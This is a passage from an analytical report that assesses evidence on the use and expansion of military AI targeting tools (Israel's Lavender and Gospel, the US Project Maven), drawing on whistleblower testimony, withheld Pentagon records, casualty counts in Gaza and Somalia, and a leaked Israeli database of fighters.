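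Three officers told the Times that some units treated a man as a confirmed militant simply because Lavender listed him. But at least eight said checks varied from unit to unit, and some officers confirmed a man only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. The sources for Abraham's article were probably describing a real practice, but not one the whole army followed.

The Times gives less support to Abraham's claim that a model scored people. Citing 16 soldiers and officials, it describes Lavender as one of several databases that held suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses. That is closer to the army's description of Lavender as "simply a database" than to Abraham's description of a machine that rates nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. The newspaper says other systems, such as the Gospel, automatically cross-referenced phone calls, satellite images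 and phone signals.

Six truthful witnesses are enough to prove that something happened, but not how often, especially if several served in the same place. More witnesses help only if they come from different units.

Manson could compare the accounts of people who had disagreed inside the project, and Kraus credits her with often setting out the conflicting versions. But Manson told The Wire China that Cukor, who ran Maven day to day, never gave her operational details. Her book is therefore better evidence of what he wanted from the software than of what it did in any particular attack.

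### Maven's closed files

Reporters depend on insiders partly because they can't get the records. In March 2018 a reporter for The Intercept, an American news site, asked the Pentagon for documents about Google's work on Maven. He used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The Intercept (2019) reported that the Pentagon found 5,000 pages and withheld all of them.

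The Pentagon's acting chief management officer provided the legal basis that December by exempting Maven's "infrastructure, technical, and program information" from disclosure. Hershman (2018) argued in *Determination of the Chief Management Officer* that an adversary could use this information to find weaknesses in the military's AI and endanger its personnel. Reporters were still encountering the exemption years later.

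The exemption covers almost everything that could serve as a baseline for tracking changes in Maven's scope, including the training data, the "ontology" (the set of categories the software uses), and information on the technology's purpose and use. The Pentagon had said in a news release that Maven would detect 38 classes of object. If it had published the full list, an outsider could have compared it with later versions to see which kinds of target the developers had added.

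Hershman's argument is reasonable for some of this material, because an enemy who knew the 38 classes could hide missiles in a vehicle that wasn't among them. But the argument is a poor reason for withholding all 5,000 pages. Steven Aftergood, a secrecy specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, doubted that every page had to be withheld. He called the blanket exemption "the path of least resistance" for an agency that wants to avoid a detailed review.

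Contract records are another possible source, but Poulson reports in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that the Pentagon has confirmed the removal of some Maven-related records from public procurement databases. Internal documents sometimes reach the public much later. The Intercept (2023) published a Pentagon investigation of a drone strike that had killed a woman and a child in Somalia more than five years earlier.

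### Who speaks, and at what risk

People who talk to reporters are not a random sample of those who served. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) describes the journalists behind the Lavender article as independent and left-leaning. Officers troubled by the bombing were more likely to approach such journalists than officers who thought the checks were adequate.

Witnesses also have motives that can distort their accounts. An analyst may prefer to blame a machine for a death that he approved, a founder of Maven may want credit for a success, and a military spokesman has reasons to deny wrongdoing. But some of Abraham's sources described conduct that reflects badly on them, such as approving a name after 20 seconds, so they are less likely to have invented it.

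Testimony is also more credible when people who disagree about a practice describe it in the same way. Several sources for the investigation of Unit 8200 defended the storage of Palestinian calls, so hostility to the project can't explain their account.

Most of the Times's sources stayed anonymous because the army had barred them from speaking publicly. Documents can partly make up for the details anonymous witnesses have to withhold, but a soldier who copies documents takes a greater risk than one who only talks to a reporter.

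American law forbids reprisals against service members who lawfully take a concern to Congress or an inspector general, but it does not protect people who give classified documents to journalists. Daniel Hale, a former US Air Force intelligence analyst, received a 45-month prison sentence in 2021 for leaking documents about drone warfare. In Israel, Anat Kamm went to prison in 2011 for copying military documents during her service and giving them to a reporter at the newspaper Haaretz. The reporter had used some of them to argue that commanders were approving killings that a Supreme Court ruling restricted.

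An internal reporting channel could work faster than the press and keep secrets from an enemy. It would be most useful for expansion that nobody ordered, because a senior officer who learned that a unit was skipping checks could stop it that day. If that officer had ordered the expansion, the complaint would have to go to someone outside the chain of command, such as a legislator with security clearance. The rules would also have to let soldiers report a change in targets without first showing that it was illegal.

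### Counting the dead

Casualty recorders work outside the military. For each reported strike, they collect local news, social media posts, witness accounts, names of the dead and official statements. They rate the strength of the evidence and give a range for the number of victims.

An alleged American drone strike in the Somali town of El Adde in October 2018 wounded a woman and several children, according to local media. Airwars recorded three to five civilians injured, classed the strike as a "single source claim" and marked the harm as "contested" because of competing claims about who was responsible. The evidence is often much better. For an Israeli attack on Gaza's Jabalia refugee camp in October 2023, Airwars recorded 126 to 143 civilians and 12 to 24 fighters killed.

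Airwars documented 136 Israeli strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period anywhere in about a decade of work. The figure was published in 2024 with the text of the new orders, and it helped to show that the orders had affected who died. Without that text, readers could have seen from the figure that something had changed, but they could not have identified the change.

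A rise in civilian deaths doesn't by itself show whether an army is attacking more kinds of people or killing more civilians in each strike. Suppose an army attacks only commanders, makes 20 strikes a month and kills five civilians in each, or 100 in total. If it starts attacking junior fighters too and makes 80 strikes a month, still killing five civilians in each, the total rises to 400. The total would also rise to 400 if the army kept to 20 strikes on commanders but killed 20 civilians in each.

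Records of individual strikes can distinguish these two cases, because they show whether there were 80 small attacks or 20 large ones. In Gaza, though, one order both widened the range of targets and raised the level of accepted harm. Other practices also made strikes deadlier. Bombs of 1,000 or 2,000 pounds made up 90% of the munitions that Israel dropped in the first two weeks, and the army rarely fired the warning shots at roofs that it had used in earlier wars.

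Officers also relied on poor estimates of how many people were in a building. They divided Gaza into 620 sectors, used phone signals to estimate how many residents had left each one, and assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. A strike that killed 15 people could therefore result from a high limit, a heavy bomb or a bad estimate under a low limit. To tell these causes apart, an investigator would need to know who the target was and how many deaths officers had expected.

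Widening the target category can even reduce the official civilian toll. If new rules classify a money changer as a militant, his death no longer appears as civilian harm. Experts told The Intercept (2019) that looser targeting standards might be one reason the US military counted some civilians killed in Somalia as combatants.

### One death in Iraq

The February 2024 strikes that Moore discussed gave investigators a rare chance to connect a named victim with AI. US forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed one civilian, and Airwars and The Independent identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. His brother said he was standing a few metres from a parked car when a missile hit it. The family had received a letter of condolence from the United States.

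When the investigators asked about AI, Central Command first replied that there was no indication anyone had used it at any point in choosing the target. It then said that it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those Moore had described. If the second answer is correct, the first is little evidence that AI was not used.

Casualty recorders had established the victim's name and where he died, and the military had admitted responsibility, but the recorders still could not find out whether software had picked out the car. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and says none covered the technology behind the choice of target, so even a full set of these assessments would probably not show whether software had picked out a target.

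Outside records matter because official figures can be incomplete. As of 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of attacks in Somalia, according to The Intercept (2020). In 2025 it stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026). To reconstruct an attack on the Somali town of Jamaame, The Guardian (2026) had to use photographs, video, witness accounts and X-rays of children's wounds.

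The military sometimes acknowledges civilian deaths in strikes that outside groups have documented. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has accepted that it killed these civilians in two attacks in Yemen in 2025. Airwars had documented that campaign strike by strike. But Zahn's *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (2026) reports that the military has still not accounted for dozens of other victims from that year.

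### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published the first attempt to measure whether Maven changed the harm from American strikes. Shabibi compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after the software arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives his figures. The third row below shows deaths per strike.

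| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Share of strikes with civilians reported killed or hurt | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, because 153 strikes as deadly as the earlier ones would have killed about 60 civilians. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few strikes, chance alone would produce a difference of that size about one time in four.

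American policy changed at nearly the same time. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that this replaced President Obama's requirement of near certainty before a strike with the looser rules US forces followed in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. Shabibi acknowledges the change and adds that officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes. The looser rules applied for about nine months of the "before" period and all of the "after" period.

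Strikes were also increasing before Maven arrived. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than triple the previous year's total, and Maven reached Somalia only in the last weeks of that year. Airwars data cited by The War Horse show 19 strikes in Somalia in 2016. If that count is comparable with Shabibi's, most of his 64 "before" strikes took place in 2017.

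Strike and casualty figures from later years also suggest that policy mattered more than software. Civilian deaths and injuries in Somalia fell significantly from 2020, according to an Airwars report described in Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths*, even though Maven was spreading through the US military. After Trump loosened the rules again in 2025, strikes reached 124, more than under Bush, Obama and Biden combined (DeCamp, *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia*, 2026). But Maven's user base has more than quadrupled since early 2024, so software may have contributed to the latest rise.

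Airwars may also have attributed some strikes to the wrong country. A UN analysis covering almost the same months as the "before" period described 14 of 74 air strikes as "US supported" and blamed Kenyan forces for 42 of the 57 civilian casualties, according to an article archived by News Sniffer. If Airwars counted some Kenyan strikes as American in that period, the true rise in American strikes was larger than the study suggests.

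Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions over almost 19 years. Shabibi's minimum for four of those years is 104, which is higher than Airwars' minimum for the whole period. His study may include strikes with weaker evidence of American responsibility, or Airwars may have revised its records.

The organisation keeping the records also changed when Airwars took over the Somalia data from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in spring 2019, during the "after" period. Airwars reported that it then spent nine months reviewing the whole collection and found significantly more civilian harm than earlier counts had shown. The review should have made the two periods more comparable, but some local reports from 2016 may have disappeared by then.

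Maven's arrival date is also a poor guide to when troops used it. Special operations troops disconnected the software at first, so some strikes counted as "after" Maven's arrival took place without it. A before-and-after comparison would therefore understate any effect Maven had, good or bad.

The study weakens the claim that Maven protected civilians, because harm per strike did not visibly fall. But Maven might have made strikes safer than they would otherwise have been under the looser rules. Comparing April to November 2017 with the same months of 2018 would be fairer, because the looser rules applied in both periods and Maven was present only in the second. There were so few strikes that the comparison might still be inconclusive unless the Pentagon disclosed which ones had used the software.

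### The Israeli army's own list of dead fighters

In August 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian published figures from a classified database kept by Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate. The database listed 47,653 people whom the directorate considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. As of May 2025, it recorded about 8,900 of them as dead, 7,330 with certainty and 1,570 as "probably dead".

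Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so the named fighters made up about 17% of the dead. The journalists concluded that at least 83% were civilians. If only the fighters whose deaths were certain are counted, the civilian share rises to 86%.

Intelligence sources said the database probably missed some fighters, including those the army could not identify by name and people who fought without belonging to either group. If the true number of dead fighters was twice the database's count, civilians would still make up about 66% of the total. Researchers think the ministry's count also misses many deaths. Including them could raise or lower the civilian share, depending on how many were civilians.

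The army confirmed that the database exists but gave two different answers about the figures. In late July, it told +972 Magazine and Local Call that counting dead militants was a complex process, but did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, after The Guardian asked about the same data, the army said the figures were incorrect and did not match those in its systems. It did not explain the discrepancy or immediately say why its answer had changed.

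Israeli leaders had publicly claimed that about 20,000 militants had been killed. An intelligence source said that some of the higher claims probably came from an older count by the army's Southern Command that was based on officers' reports, without a list of names. Another source, who had accompanied troops in Gaza, said, "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death." Critics of the Phoenix programme in Vietnam made much the same allegation. Even if the article's highest estimate of 23,000 dead militants were correct, more than half of the 53,000 dead would be civilians.

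The database was much better evidence than a commander's estimate because intelligence staff linked each death they considered certain to specific evidence. But the journalists obtained only the totals, so they could not check individual names. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reports a separate estimate by ACLED, an organisation that tracks armed conflict. That estimate covers only the months from March 2025, so it can't confirm the figure for the whole war.

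These figures do not measure the effect of AI, because they combine deaths from Israeli air strikes, artillery and rifle fire. The ranks in the database are more relevant to mission expansion. The army believed it had killed only 100 to 300 senior Hamas operatives, so the vast majority of the dead fighters were junior. That is consistent with the order to widen targeting, but ground combat would also kill mostly junior fighters. An investigator would need to know the cause of each death and the reason for each attack to tell how many people died because the army widened its target list.

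### Support grades

Testimony to journalists and leaked documents get the highest grade as evidence. Soldiers and records revealed an Israeli order that widened targeting, and the army later acknowledged that its rules had changed. The disputed accounts of how units used Lavender are weaker evidence.

This report gives protected reporting inside the military the middle grade. Officers in Gaza knew that some units were skipping checks, but no complaint through official channels is publicly known to have exposed the expansion of an AI targeting tool.

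Freedom of information requests also get the middle grade. The Pentagon's files on Maven probably contain evidence of how its use grew, but an exemption from disclosure has kept them from the public.

Casualty recording also gets the middle grade. Airwars recorded the sharp rise in deadly strikes in October 2023, but reporters needed soldiers and military records to connect it to a change in orders. The Somalia study does not raise the grade, because it cannot separate Maven's effect from the effect of the looser rules.
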